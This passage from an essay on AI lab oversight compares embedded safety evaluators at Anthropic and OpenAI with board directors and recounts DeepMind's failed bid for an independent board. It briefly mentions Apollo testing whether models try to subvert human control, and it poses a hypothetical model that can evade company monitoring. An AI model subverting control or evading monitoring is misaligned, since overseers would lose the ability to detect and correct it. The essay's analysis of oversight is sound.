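Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

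The point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, because a regulator with legal powers backs them. Anthropic has only promised to give METR access. The social ties matter less while METR publishes conclusions the company disputes, as it did in November, but the same kind of ties complicated Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's board seats.

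### Narrower terms at OpenAI

Altman made a similar promise on September 12. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, each with an agreed scope:

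- Apollo Research is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behavior that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December.
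- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they can talk in any depth. An employee alarmed by the October firing of three safety researchers would have little reason to take that risk. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

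OpenAI also has more control over what the assessors publish. It can ask for delays and redact confidential information, though Apollo's terms don't let it remove a finding just for being unfavorable. Apollo can't report what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits as essential to the agreement.

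In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. That seems right, since Goodfire's findings go mainly to the people it would be assessing.

#### A route to the safety committee

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. It will examine at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public would therefore learn nothing from this pilot about a model like the unreleased one that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

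OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. The findings could help Kolter and Christiano a good deal by giving them test results that don't come from OpenAI's own staff.

### Compared with a director

| Position | Access | Freedom to publish | Power to block a release | Who can end it |
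|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Whatever the other directors see, much of it written by managers | Very little | One vote | The shareholders, members or trust that can remove her |
| Board observer | Board papers and meetings, minus what the company withholds | Usually none | None | The company, as far as the contract allows |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Its own conclusions, with redactions | None | Anthropic |
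| OpenAI's assessors | Agreed models, records and people | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays | None | OpenAI, which can decline to renew short pilots |

Evaluators have better access than directors and can publish more of what they learn. Within a month, METR's report led to calls for new regulation and questions from a parliamentary committee. No safety director has had a comparable public effect while in office, because directors must keep most of what they know confidential.

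A vote matters more when managers have heard the warning and want to go ahead anyway. Suppose an evaluator finds on Monday that a model due for release on Friday can evade the company's monitoring. The evaluator can tell the safety team and start writing a report, which the company may spend weeks redacting. A director who hears about the finding can ask for an emergency meeting, and if enough directors vote to delay the release, managers are legally bound to wait. Managers can't dismiss the director for asking, whereas the evaluator has access only because the company allows it.

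Even so, a safety funder with little bargaining power may gain more by getting all the directors better information than by getting a single vote. It could ask the company to send evaluators' unredacted reports to the whole board and to let evaluators brief directors without managers present. Anthropic's safety committee doesn't need Parliament's powers to ask for the missing evidence, and could start now by asking METR for such a briefing.

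### DeepMind's attempt to get an independent board

DeepMind's founders ran the company, so they knew more about it than any observer or evaluator. But after they sold it, they still couldn't get the board they wanted.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an ethics board a condition of the sale. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put that board in control of any human-level AI DeepMind built. Google didn't publish the agreement or name the board's members.

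In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. They considered a legal form that nonprofits use. In 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland about a plan to separate from Google. In reported versions of the plan, Google would have kept funding DeepMind and using its research, while an independent board oversaw the most advanced systems.

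In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that Google had ended the talks. A panel made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

#### Bargaining after a sale

Before the sale, the founders could refuse to sign, and Facebook was reportedly interested in buying the company too. Afterward, Google owned all the shares and could replace DeepMind's directors at any time, including any safety advocate on DeepMind's own board.

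DeepMind also needed Google's money. It lost £477 million (about $600 million) in 2019, and that year Google's parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. To cover the 2019 loss, a donor would have needed to give about 60 times what Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI each year. Google had little reason to hand control of such an expensive investment to outsiders, and its parent company's directors would have struggled to justify doing so to shareholders.

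The founders could still threaten to leave with their best researchers. Under Hart and Moore's model, this threat seems to have been fairly weak, because Google had DeepMind's technology, its own computers and, in Google Brain, hundreds of people who knew how to use both. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no comparable resources to rely on in 2023.

The 2014 agreement, as reported, also depended on an event that might be decades away, and the two sides could disagree about whether it had happened. A more useful agreement would have taken effect on the day of the sale and specified who chose the ethics board, what its members could see and which decisions they could block. It would also have been public, so that outsiders could tell if Google ignored it.

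Early investors could have pressed for such terms. Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Once Google owned every share, he had no votes, so a safety funder in his position would have needed a contractual veto over the sale.
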